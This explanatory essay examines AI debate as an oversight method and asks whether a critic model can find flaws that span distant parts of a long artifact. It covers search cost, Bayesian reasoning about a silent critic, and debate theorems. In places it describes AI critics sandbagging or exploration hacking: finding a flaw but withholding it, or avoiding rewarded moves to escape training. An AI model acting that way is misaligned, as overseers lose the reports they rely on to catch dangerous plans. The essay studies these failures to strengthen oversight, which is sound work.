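# AI debate as oversight when the debater cannot find the flaw

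## How debate is meant to expose a flaw spread across a large artifact

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check unaided. Two systems argue opposing sides before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict determines each system's reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The proposal relies on the claim that telling a lie in such a game is harder than refuting one, and they acknowledged that only experiments could show where the claim holds.

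The appeal of debate is easiest to see with very long documents. In Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one. If a second AI system points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a person can quickly decide whether it is right.

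The artifact is the large piece of work under review, such as a contract, a codebase, a novel or a plan. In the contract example, the flaw is in a few lines that a critic can point to. Large artifacts can also contain two passages, far apart, that contradict each other even though each is correct on its own.

### One round of debate

Suppose an AI system has written a plan for moving a hospital into a new building. The plan has 300 sections, and the judge must decide whether it is safe to carry out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models on mathematics problems with a form of debate that carries over to the plan with one change. A round goes like this:

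1. The generator, which is the system whose work is on trial, writes the plan.
2. The critic, a second system, reads the plan and writes a short objection.
3. In a longer version of the game, the generator replies to the objection.
4. The judge reads the exchange and votes for or against the plan.
5. The votes become reward. If the generator's share of the votes is r, the generator receives r and the critic receives 1 − r.

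Kenton and colleagues used an AI judge and sampled its verdict eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favored the generator, it would earn 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model played both roles under different instructions, and each player's private reasoning was hidden from the judge and the other player. The judge was a weaker model that was not updated during training. In the 2018 version, the debaters have no fixed roles. Each states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements. That version is also zero-sum.

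Debate about a large artifact differs only in what the judge sees. A judge can read the whole solution to a mathematics problem, but would not want to read all 300 sections of a plan for every verdict. For material of that size, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it in their statements. The revealed parts must be genuine, so a critic may choose which sentence of the plan to quote but may not invent one.

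The critic is rewarded only when the judge votes against the plan, so it should raise the worst flaw it knows. Complaining that the paragraphs of section 88 are out of order might win one vote in eight, for a reward of 0.125. Showing that the operating theatres will lose power might win all eight. The critic also needs only one good objection. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating among people, where a speaker loses marks for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. In AI debate, the critic can ignore 299 sound arguments and attack the bad one. A generator that expects such a critic should repair the flaw before the debate begins.

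"Worst" here means worst in the judge's view, which can differ from what is actually worst. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. They restored the balance by penalising critiques that ran over a limit of between 50 and 150 words, which leaves room for little more than two quotations and a sentence or two of explanation.

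Adversarial selection means letting a debater trying to win choose which parts of the artifact the judge sees. Irving and colleagues tested it on a small scale with pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were picked at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. They then had an honest debater and a lying one, each committed in advance to a digit, take turns choosing the pixels, and the judge sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the pictures. The judge still saw only six pixels, but the debaters saw the whole picture and could try out 10,000 continuations against the judge itself before each move. The experiment shows that well-chosen evidence can help a weak judge, but it largely assumes that the debaters can find that evidence.

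### Two sections that are fine alone

Section 12 of the hospital plan covers the weekend when the electricity supply switches from the old building to the new one. The hospital relies on generator B during the switch. Section 241, in the maintenance schedule, schedules generator B's annual service for the same weekend.

Section 12 describes a sensible changeover that relies on a power source, and section 241 schedules a service of that source, which is due, for the same weekend. An engineer who reads only one of these sections finds nothing to correct, but the hospital will have no power that weekend.

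A cross-cutting flaw appears only when somebody reads two or more distant parts of an artifact together. A local flaw, such as a misplaced decimal point in a fuel requirement, is visible within a single piece of the text. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted cross-cutting flaws in contracts and technical specifications to see which reviewers would catch them. One of his contracts contained clauses that a lawyer could each draft on purpose but that conflict with one another. One section capped an indemnity at 200%, while another left data breaches with no cap. The contract also sent all disputes to arbitration but elsewhere gave a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination.

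Chunk-by-chunk review, the obvious way to check a very long artifact, divides it into fixed pieces in advance and checks each one mostly on its own. If thirty reviewers take ten sections each of the hospital plan, section 12 goes to the second reviewer and section 241 to the twenty-fifth. Both reviewers check their sections carefully and pass them. Together the thirty have read every line of the plan, but they have missed the flaw that makes the hospital lose power. Better reviewers would miss it too, because nothing in either reviewer's sections is wrong by itself.

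Fukui measured this loss in a re-run on two of his documents. A single AI model that read the whole document reported 87.5% of the planted contradictions. He then split each document among five instances of the same model, so that the two halves of every contradiction went to different instances, and combined their findings into one report. Detection fell to 15.0%. *ContraVis* (2026), which presents a tool for finding contradictions in legal contracts, describes the same problem with fixed-size pieces. To address it, the tool links related paragraphs so that a reviewer who opens one clause can also see the clauses that bear on it, which helps where the links are right.

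A critic in a debate can draw on any part of the plan. It can quote section 12, where the hospital runs on generator B over the changeover weekend, and section 241, where generator B is out of service that same weekend. The judge then compares the generator names and the dates. If the plan provides for a spare generator to be hired in a third section, the other side will quote that, and the judge reads one more sentence. The judge can check all this in about a minute without reading the other 298 or so sections.

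The researcher Beth Barnes described this kind of search in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). One debater has a tree of claims and supporting claims, and the other works through it looking for a flawed leaf. The judge has to look at only one path. The generator problem fits this picture a little awkwardly, since the critic must compare two leaves from different parts of the tree, neither of which is flawed on its own.

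It is also a convenient example, because the whole conflict fits into two short quotations. Many flaws are more spread out. The research group Ought (2020) had people judge claims about film reviews, with each judge seeing a single step of the argument and a few brief quotations for and against it. One false claim was that a film's activists were at high school. The review called them "kids" and "brats", and the signs that they were older were scattered through the text, so the people writing rebuttals struggled to fit them into a short quotation. A debate judge, who sees the whole exchange, would be better placed than Ought's judges were, but the critic would still need more words and the judge more time. Other flaws have no decisive passages at all. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) concede that debating whether a research paper contains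 untrue claims might not catch errors that are harmless individually but harmful together.

### When nobody raises the pair

The judge's minute of work begins only after a debater has put section 12 next to section 241, so the example depends on a debater finding that pair. The rules of debate reward finding it but don't guarantee that either debater will.

Matching the debaters' strength doesn't help much either. Irving and colleagues ask for debaters of roughly equal ability, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other could not refute, and they achieve this by using the same model on both sides. But two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. If the model missed the clash while writing the plan, its copy may well miss it while reading. In that case, the judge votes for the plan, the generator receives the full reward, and training reinforces the habits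 that produced the flaw.

A debater can fail to raise the pair for three quite different reasons.

**Search cost** is the work a debater must do to find a flaw, as distinct from the judge's work to confirm it. A critic may be able to recognise the conflict between the two sections when it compares them, but run out of time or compute before it reaches them. An extreme case is the obfuscated argument, which is built so that neither debater can feasibly find its error. *Debate update*, a post on the problem, describes arguments so large that a naive search is unlikely to find the few bad steps. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can say only that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

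**Exploration failure** means that a debater never learns a winning move because it never tried it in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that a model tries and is rewarded for. Suppose the critic spent its training checking sections one at a time and won often enough with local flaws. It might never have traced a piece of equipment through the whole plan, so training never reinforced that move. Such a critic would look elsewhere even if it had the time and ability to find the clash. Irving and colleagues worried about a related problem, in which both debaters become honest, have no more lies to expose, and forget how to expose them.

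**Sandbagging** is deliberately performing below one's ability. Here, the critic finds the clash but does not report it. It loses reward by staying silent, so it would do so only if it had a goal other than winning the debate. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model sandbags during training by avoiding moves that would earn reward, so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that withhold good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. Their argument for the safety of debate requires some guarantee that this is not happening.

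The judge cannot tell these failures apart. In each case, the critic either has no objection to the plan or complains about the paragraph order in section 88, and nothing in the transcript points to generator B. A plan with no flaw would produce the same transcript, so the judge cannot tell whether a failure has occurred at all. The difference matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because more computing time may help a critic that ran out of it but won't help one that is deliberately keeping quiet.

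### When the judge has the flaw in front of them

Debate can also fail when the critic quotes both sections and the judge passes the plan anyway. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar failure with AI judges on programming and logic tasks. In three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, adding a critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate than hearing the proposer alone. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking after the critic had spoken. The judge treated the objection as an opinion to summarise along with everything else, although it could have tested the claim.

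People may judge debates better than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and in some they got worse.

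If the judge makes a mistake, the objection is still in the transcript, where a second judge or a later auditor can read it and reverse the verdict. Carro and colleagues got their best results from human judges by pooling several of them in a weighted vote. But adding judges doesn't help if neither debater has mentioned the conflict between sections 12 and 241, because the judges can't vote on an objection that was never raised.

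## What it costs to find the flaw, and what silence proves

A critic that has not yet found the clash over generator B doesn't know which two sections of the hospital plan conflict. Reading the plan once means reading 300 sections, but comparing every section with every other means checking 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. Some conflicts appear only when somebody reads three sections together, and there are 300 × 299 × 298 / 6 = 4,455,100 triples. If each section runs to 500 words, the whole plan is 150,000 words long, but reading it pair by pair means reading about 45 million words.

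Once the critic has named two sections, the judge reads only those two, however long the plan is. The critic of a 600-section plan has twice as much to read as the critic of a 300-section plan, about four times as many pairs of sections to compare and about eight times as many triples.

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, found the same imbalance in short stories. They planted plot holes by taking a fact from the first act and contradicting it later. By their count, the number of possible plot holes grows at least with the square of the number of sentences. To check that a planted contradiction had worked, they showed a model the altered lines and asked only about those, which they call a much simpler problem. The checking model was in the judge's position, while a model that has to search the whole story is in the critic's.

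A computer can easily make 44,850 comparisons, but checking every pair worked poorly when Sclar and colleagues tried it on their stories. They used a small model trained to recognise when one sentence contradicts another. It tested every ordered pair of sentences and reported the pair it rated most contradictory. This method scored 0.04, and it scored zero on longer stories, which averaged about 2,700 words. Answering "no error" every time would have scored 0.50 on the same scale, because half the stories had no error. The method raised too many false alarms, because two sentences can look contradictory on their own but be consistent in the context of the whole story.

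The hospital plan would have the same problem. A checker given only two sections at a time can't determine whether a third calls for hiring a spare generator. A better model would make fewer mistakes per pair, but there are a great many pairs. If it wrongly flagged one harmless pair in a hundred, it would produce about 450 false alarms along with the real clash. At a minute each, the judge would need seven and a half hours to review them. In a debate that allows only one short objection, the critic would have to pick out the real clash itself.

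### An index of facts

A person checking the plan would probably not compare sections in pairs at all. They would keep a list of the equipment and who needs it when. A critic can do the same:

1. Read each section once and write down its facts, recording for each one the thing it concerns, the date, the state of the thing and the section number.
2. Sort the list by thing and date.
3. Compare only the facts that land next to each other.

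The entry from Section 12 is "generator B, changeover weekend, in use", and the entry from Section 241 is "generator B, changeover weekend, out of service". Sorting the entries puts these two next to each other.

Suppose each section yields ten facts. That makes 3,000 entries, and comparing every entry with every other would take about 4.5 million comparisons. If the entries fall into 600 groups of five, each group contains ten pairs, so the critic makes 6,000 comparisons. A plan twice as long has twice as many groups, so the work grows nearly in proportion to the plan's length. This holds only while the groups stay small. An index that filed facts under "the hospital" would put almost every section in one group, and the critic would again face the 44,850 pairs of sections.

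*EnSI-RAG* (2026) describes such an index, built for answering questions about long documents. Each entry combines an entity, its type and one of its properties, such as a singer's place of birth, and points to every passage that mentions that combination. The system keeps all of those passages even when they contradict one another. This matters to a critic because an index that recorded only one "correct" status for generator B would omit one side of the conflict.

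*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the search method matters. It gave models packets of 700 memos containing 2,500 statements about people, organisations and objects. In each packet, 15 memos contradict what the others establish, and no contradiction is visible in a single memo. For example, one memo might say that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, a second might give her a slot on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third might put the course's teacher on Friday at 2 p.m. Finding that conflict requires combining all three memos, and 700 memos make nearly 57 million triples. Pham and colleagues point out that a solver can avoid checking most of these by reading the packet once, building a table of relationships and checking every claim against it. A solver that runs a new search for each suspicious claim keeps rereading the same memos and can miss conflicts that emerge only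 from combining several.

They ran the models directly and inside harnesses, which are programs that control what text a model sees and what tools it can use. Reading the packet directly, GPT-5.6-sol named exactly the right 15 memos 44% of the time. With a harness called mini-swe-agent, which lets it work on the memos as files and run scripts, it was right every time, at about $0.58 per packet. A harness called RLM, in which the model calls further copies of itself on parts of the text, was more expensive at $7.23 per packet but reached only 92%. OpenCode also offers files and scripts, but with it the model was right only 10% of the time.

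In the direct reading, the model had all 700 memos in front of it at once, including every pair and triple, and still failed on more than half the packets. The task also asked for exactly 15 memos, so finding only 12 showed that the search was incomplete, whereas the critic of a hospital plan has no such number to aim for.

### Conflicts without a shared name

The index works for generator B because both sections call it generator B. Suppose instead that section 30 moves intensive-care patients by lift on the Saturday of the changeover, and section 150's list of the circuits that generator B can supply omits the lifts. An index files section 30 under "lifts" and section 150 under "generator B", so nobody compares them. To see the problem, a critic has to know that lifts need electricity, remember from section 12 where the electricity is coming from, and notice that the lifts are missing from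 the list. Sclar and colleagues make a similar point about stories, whose contradictions often depend on common sense that the text never states.

Inconsistent naming can make a detector miss even an explicit conflict. *Time as Structure* (2026) reports on a detector that looks for contradictions between legal documents by extracting events and their dates. It found all five planted conflicts in the documents used to develop it, but only one of four in a new set. In one miss, it had not extracted the event. In another, it had named the same thing in Dutch on one run and in English on the next. Nine conflicts are too few to give a reliable rate, but every miss happened before the detector compared anything, so more comparisons would not have helped.

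A looser filter can catch some of these. *LegalWiz* (2025), which looks for contradictions in synthetic legal documents, uses a fast search to pick out likely pairs of sentences instead of comparing every pair. A smaller model then tests those pairs, and a larger one reviews any that the smaller model marks as contradictory or uncertain. Such a filter might connect "generator B" with "the standby set in the east basement", but it would be less likely to connect a list of circuits with a patient transfer. The larger model never reviews a pair that the filter has dropped.

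A second task from Pham and colleagues is closer to the lift problem. Models must find the five pairs among 200 computer programs that do the same thing. Matching programs can look less alike than programs that behave differently, so a solver has to work out what each program is for. The best combination of model and harness found the exact set of five pairs 52% of the time, compared with 100% for the best on the memos. Finding equivalent programs differs from finding flaws, but both require matching things that don't share a label.

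The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide whether two lists, each of n strings of zeros and ones, contain a pair, one string from each, that never both have a one in the same position. The standard argument that finding such a pair takes roughly n² steps in the worst case relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch discussed in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. The argument has lost its support, but Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the new results are not known to provide a fast search.

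A generator could also make the index fail by calling the same machine by three names or spreading its schedule over ten sections. This could happen even without intent, because if critics catch flawed plans more often when the names are consistent, training will favour plans with inconsistent names.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the critic finishes and has raised no objection that holds up. How likely is it that the plan is flawed anyway?

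Imagine 1,000 plans, of which 200 have a serious flaw. The critic finds the flaw in half of those 200, so it objects to 100 plans. It says nothing about the other 100 flawed plans or the 800 sound ones. The judge therefore sees 900 debates with no objection, and the plan is flawed in 100 of them. When the critic says nothing, the risk that a plan is flawed is about 11%, down from 20%.

In general, let p be the probability that the plan has a flaw before the debate starts, and d the detection rate, which is the probability that the critic finds and reports a flaw that is there. A plan is flawed and the critic silent with probability p(1 − d). A plan is sound, and the critic therefore silent, with probability 1 − p. Adding the two gives 1 − pd for the total probability of silence, so

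probability of a flaw after silence = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Detection rate d | Risk after silence, if p = 5% | if p = 20% | if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 18% | 47% |

At a detection rate of 0.1, the judge learns almost nothing from the critic's silence. Lowering the risk of a flaw from 20% to 1% requires a detection rate of about 0.96. When the starting risk is higher, such as 50%, silence is not much reassurance unless the critic is very good.

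The formula assumes that the critic never objects to a sound plan. If the critic sometimes persuades the judge to reject one, fewer sound plans get through, so flawed plans make up a larger share of the plans accepted. With p at 20% and d at 0.5, if the critic gets one in five sound plans rejected, 13.5% of the accepted plans are flawed.

People searching for wreckage at sea use the same reasoning. Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, and several searches failed to find it. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they then chose where to look. They drew 75,000 possible positions for the wreck and gave them equal weight. After each failed search, they multiplied each position's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one.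 Positions the searchers had covered well became less likely, and those they had covered badly or not at all became more likely.

The same thing happens with a plan. Suppose that 2% of the pairs of sections (897 pairs) mention the same equipment and date, and that 80% of serious conflicts are among them. A critic with little time should check those first, because each one is about 200 times as likely to hold a conflict as one of the remaining pairs. If it checks all 897 perfectly and finds nothing, a starting risk of 20% falls to just under 5%. The remaining risk, which includes conflicts like the one over the lifts, is all in the other 43,953 pairs, so checking the first 897 again would not reduce it.

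All of these calculations need an estimate of d. Stone and colleagues capped their sensors' detection probability at 0.9 because earlier searches had shown that estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. Researchers have measured AI reviewers' detection rates on flaws they planted themselves, and those rates may not hold for conflicts that arise in a plan by accident.

### A second critic

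One way to improve on a critic with a detection rate of 0.5 is to add another. If the two miss flaws independently, both miss a given flaw with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and silence from both lowers the risk of a flaw from 20% to about 6%. Silence from five such critics would lower it to below 1%. If the critics have identical blind spots, however, each one misses exactly what the first missed, and the risk stays at the 11% that remains after one critic's silence, however many are added.

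Flight 447 carried two locator beacons, one on each flight recorder. Stone and colleagues estimated that each beacon had a 0.8 probability of surviving the crash, and that the sensors had a 0.9 probability of detecting a working beacon within range. The probability of detecting at least one beacon was therefore 0.92 if they survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they survived or failed together. Stone and colleagues settled on 0.77, giving more weight to the case where the beacons survived or failed together.

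Two ships listened for the wreck's two beacons for 31 days in the summer of 2009 and heard nothing, though the wreck was in the area they covered. Investigators later connected one recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and it gave no signal. Both beacons appear to have failed. Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons before the wreck was found, so they had also drawn a map that assumed neither worked. The wreck lay in one of that map's high-probability areas.

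Stone and colleagues handled another failed search in a way that suits debate fairly well. Aircraft had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any, which seemed unlikely if the search had been working properly. So the researchers put a probability of 0.7 on the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons, and used their calculated detection rates only for the remaining 0.3.

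A judge can allow for the same possibility with a critic. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the critic compares distant sections competently and detects 90% of conflicts, and a 30% chance that it never compares them. The overall detection rate is 0.63, and silence lowers a 20% risk to about 8.5%. Running the same critic again hardly helps. A second silence lowers the risk to about 7%, and further runs leave it there, because a critic that never compares distant sections will miss the conflict every time. Treating the runs as independent would wrongly put the risk at about 3% after the second silence and lower it further with each run.

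Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, which is a problem for debate between them. How much they share depends on the model and the artifact. Giving the second critic different instructions or a different index may help, and training it separately may help more. Even then, someone would have to measure how often the two critics miss the same flaws before multiplying their miss rates.

### Finding and reporting

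The detection rate is d = f × r, where f is the probability that the critic finds the flaw and r is the probability that it reports a flaw it has found. The difficulty of the search and exploration failure lower f, and sandbagging lowers r.

A critic that finds half of all flaws and reports every one has the same detection rate, 0.5, as a critic that finds 90% of flaws but reports only five in nine of those it finds. Silence from either leaves the risk of a flaw at 11%. If much more computing time raises the first critic's rate of finding flaws from 50% to 90%, the risk after silence drops to about 2%. If the second critic improves to finding every flaw but still reports only five in nine, the risk drops only to 10%.

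It can be hard to tell which of the two probabilities is responsible for a failure. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 46% of the debates between people that the judge got wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence, though it had every reason to want to win.

The value of r can also differ from flaw to flaw. A critic that sandbags might report every misplaced decimal point and every clash over a generator, but omit a weakness in the hospital's computer security. Its average on a set of planted flaws could still be excellent. For the security weakness, however, r is zero, so d is also zero, and the formula leaves the judge's initial estimate of the risk unchanged.

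### A hundred flaws, two ways of reviewing

Chunk-by-chunk review also has blind spots, but they are easier to predict. Suppose a very large artifact contains 100 flaws, 80 local and 20 cross-cutting. At rates invented for illustration, chunk-by-chunk review catches 90% of the local flaws and none of the cross-cutting ones. A debater that searches freely and lists everything it finds catches 60% of the local flaws and 50% of the cross-cutting ones. It misses local flaws because it skips some sections and skims others.

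| | Local (of 80) | Cross-cutting (of 20) | All (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk-by-chunk review | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Free-searching debater | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| Both, if they miss flaws independently | 77 | 10 | 87 |

Chunk-by-chunk review finds more flaws in total, and at these rates it would do so as long as cross-cutting flaws make up less than three-eighths of all flaws. The assumed rate of zero for cross-cutting flaws is a little low, since Fukui's divided reviewers still reported 15% of the contradictions, but that rate would add only three flaws here.

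Using both methods gives the best result, because each catches some flaws the other misses. The chunk reviewers miss eight local flaws, and the debater finds about five of them. This again assumes that the two methods find flaws independently. If the debater finds only local flaws that the chunk reviewers also find, the combined total is 82. In either case, ten cross-cutting flaws remain undetected.

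The same reasoning applies when the chunk reviewers find nothing. If all thirty reviewers of the hospital plan pass their sections, the judge has good evidence that the plan contains no misplaced decimal points. The probability that two sections clash stays the same, because at the rates above the reviewers never detect clashes.

The totals also matter less if the only question is whether to accept the artifact, because one decisive flaw is enough to reject it. Suppose a plan has five serious cross-cutting flaws and the critic has an even chance of finding each, independently. It will find at least one about 97% of the time, so the judge can send the plan back, but it will find all five only about 3% of the time. Debate with a single short objection is therefore much better suited to rejecting a bad plan than to listing repairs.

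One could hold a new debate after each repair. The critic would tend to find the easiest flaws first, so its detection rate would fall in later rounds, just as the judge starts to feel reassured. Repairs can also create new conflicts. Moving generator B's service to the following weekend fixes the clash with section 12, but somebody now has to check the new date against the other sections.

Chunk-by-chunk review does have one firm advantage: whoever assigns the 300 sections can make sure that each one has a reader. It covers a much smaller share of the comparisons between sections. Each reviewer's ten sections contain 45 pairs, so the thirty reviewers together see 1,350 of the 44,850 pairs, or 3%. To cover every pair, the organiser could keep the thirty blocks of ten and give each reviewer two of them, but that would take 435 reviewers, and each section would be read 29 times.

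Debate sets no minimum for how much a critic must search. A critic might read as far as section 88, decide that objecting to the paragraph order is its best chance of winning the judge's vote, and stop. A rule that it must open all 300 sections, with a log to prove it, would prevent that. But if the log records that the critic opened section 12 and, an hour later, section 241, we still can't tell whether it compared them.

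## Proofs about debaters with limited computing power

Since 2018, researchers have proved several theorems about debates with fixed rules, each giving conditions under which the honest side wins. The theorems differ in how much computation the honest side needs, which matters a great deal when that side must first find the flaw.

In most of these proofs, Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it. In the hospital example, Alice is the generator and Bob is the critic. The later proofs also treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one small question at a time, such as whether two sections conflict.

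### Debaters with unlimited power

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an astronomical number of steps, as long as a description of its current state stays small. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in this class with a much weaker judge, whose running time also grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The proof requires both debaters to play optimally.

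One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one too many. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. The counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, so at least one count is false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from some addition and subtraction, this test is all the judge has to do.

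Bob, however, has to know which half contains the false count. He can count the primes below a million himself. With numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate would take 200 rounds, which is still easy for the judge. But Bob would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps to count the primes, even with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. They avoid this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they describe the result as an analogy because they don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

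If Bob has unlimited computing power, he has already compared every pair and every larger group of sections in the hospital plan. The theorem covers what happens after he has found the conflict between sections.

### How little the judge can read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a debate the judge has to look at. They defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that the judge must inspect to decide correctly. They proved that, for every problem that an efficient debate can decide, the judge can decide correctly after inspecting a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of bits in the input. The logarithm of n is roughly the number of times n can be halved before it reaches one, so it grows very slowly.

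The proof uses cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a long calculation, and Bob gives the number of one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number and three more bits, which are the result Alice claimed for the step and the step's two inputs. The judge reads 23 bits in total for a calculation of about a million steps, and 43 for a trillion.

In the hospital plan, 16 bits are enough to name one pair of sections out of 44,850. If the plan doubles in length, Bob needs 18 bits, but he has about four times as many pairs to compare. The theorem limits only how much the judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters and do not limit the transcript's length in their definition, so the result gives no bound on how long Bob takes to find the pair he names.

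### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's computing power. If a problem takes T steps to solve, including every question a person would have to answer along the way, the honest debater needs about T log T steps. The judge asks a person only a fixed number of questions, however large T is. The honest debater can win within these limits even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

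The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest version of the protocol:

1. Alice writes out the whole procedure, predicting a person's answer wherever it calls for human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

For the hospital plan, the procedure might ask whether each pair of sections conflicts. Alice fills in 44,850 answers. Bob goes down the list, predicting each answer himself, and stops where Alice has written "no conflict" for sections 12 and 241. A person then reads those two sections. The search takes as much work as an exhaustive comparison, but computers do nearly all of it.

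*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows what Bob contributes by examining what a judge could do without him. Its protocols use a single AI system with no opponent, and they work when a small share of wrong answers would not change the final result. Roughly speaking, the judge can then spot-check. If at least 1% of the answers must be wrong to change the result, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer when the result has been changed. The paper also cites a proof that no such protocol can work for every computation. When the result depends on every answer being right, the judge would have to check them all.

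In the hospital list, for example, a single false "no conflict" makes a dangerous plan look safe, and 300 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. Bob can find it because he goes through the entire list, so a second debater helps here mainly by searching.

The drawback is that Alice has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. For software, she would have to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an extreme case in which the written argument would be about as long as all the data used to train the model, even though the model has learned shortcuts for reaching the answer quickly. A guarantee that the honest side needs only T log T steps doesn't help when T is that large.

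### Errors that neither debater can find

In recursive debate, the debaters write out only one branch of the argument, as in the prime-counting example. Alice gives a few subclaims that together support her answer, Bob picks one to challenge, and Alice breaks that one down further. One branch is enough to expose an error only if Bob picks a branch that contains one.

In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can't find the flaw. *Debate update* illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. To deny that it has any prime factors, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. If it could reliably tell which, it could factor RSA-2048.

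The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side's proof that the test works, claiming that one of the steps must be wrong without saying which. Any step of that proof the judge examines will be correct, but so will almost every step of the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano, who led the work, didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest side might persuade the judge that mistakes in its own proof would be much easier to find. They had more trouble with physics questions debated by people. In the strategy they describe, a dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, then argues for that subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support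 almost anything. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly mapped two of them, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. The biggest disagreement over any claim at the end of a branch was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%.

They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if picking branches at random would turn up a flaw. The argument must either be small compared with the available computing power or be robust enough that only many mistakes could make it wrong. In a 1,000-step argument, 20 random checks have a 2% chance of finding a single bad step, but a 99% chance of finding at least one if 200 steps are bad.

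Barnes and Christiano add that there would be little need for elaborate debate rules if there were enough computing power to check every step. Both debaters could write out their full proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them. This works best on a proof, where each step is listed with the earlier steps it relies on. In the hospital plan, nothing in section 12 refers to section 241, so somebody would have to add a comparison of the two sections to the argument before the checker could assess it.

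### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's job. He no longer has to say where the error is. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice wins by showing that his probabilities are off. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
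2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims whose answers together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He gives them jointly, so he can say that exactly one of ten is false without saying which.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the larger claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The bigger the gap, the more she gains or loses. If she said "about right", nothing changes hands.
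5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that claim at higher stakes.
6. When the remaining question is simple enough, the judge answers it directly, and the protocol scores Bob's last probability against that answer.

Alice's total gain equals Bob's total loss. Suppose Bob gives a 30% chance that most of five studies support a drug, but then gives each study, independently, a 90% chance of supporting it. His later estimates imply a 99% chance that most of the studies support the drug. If Alice said that 30% was too low, she gains an average of 0.69 times the stakes for that round.

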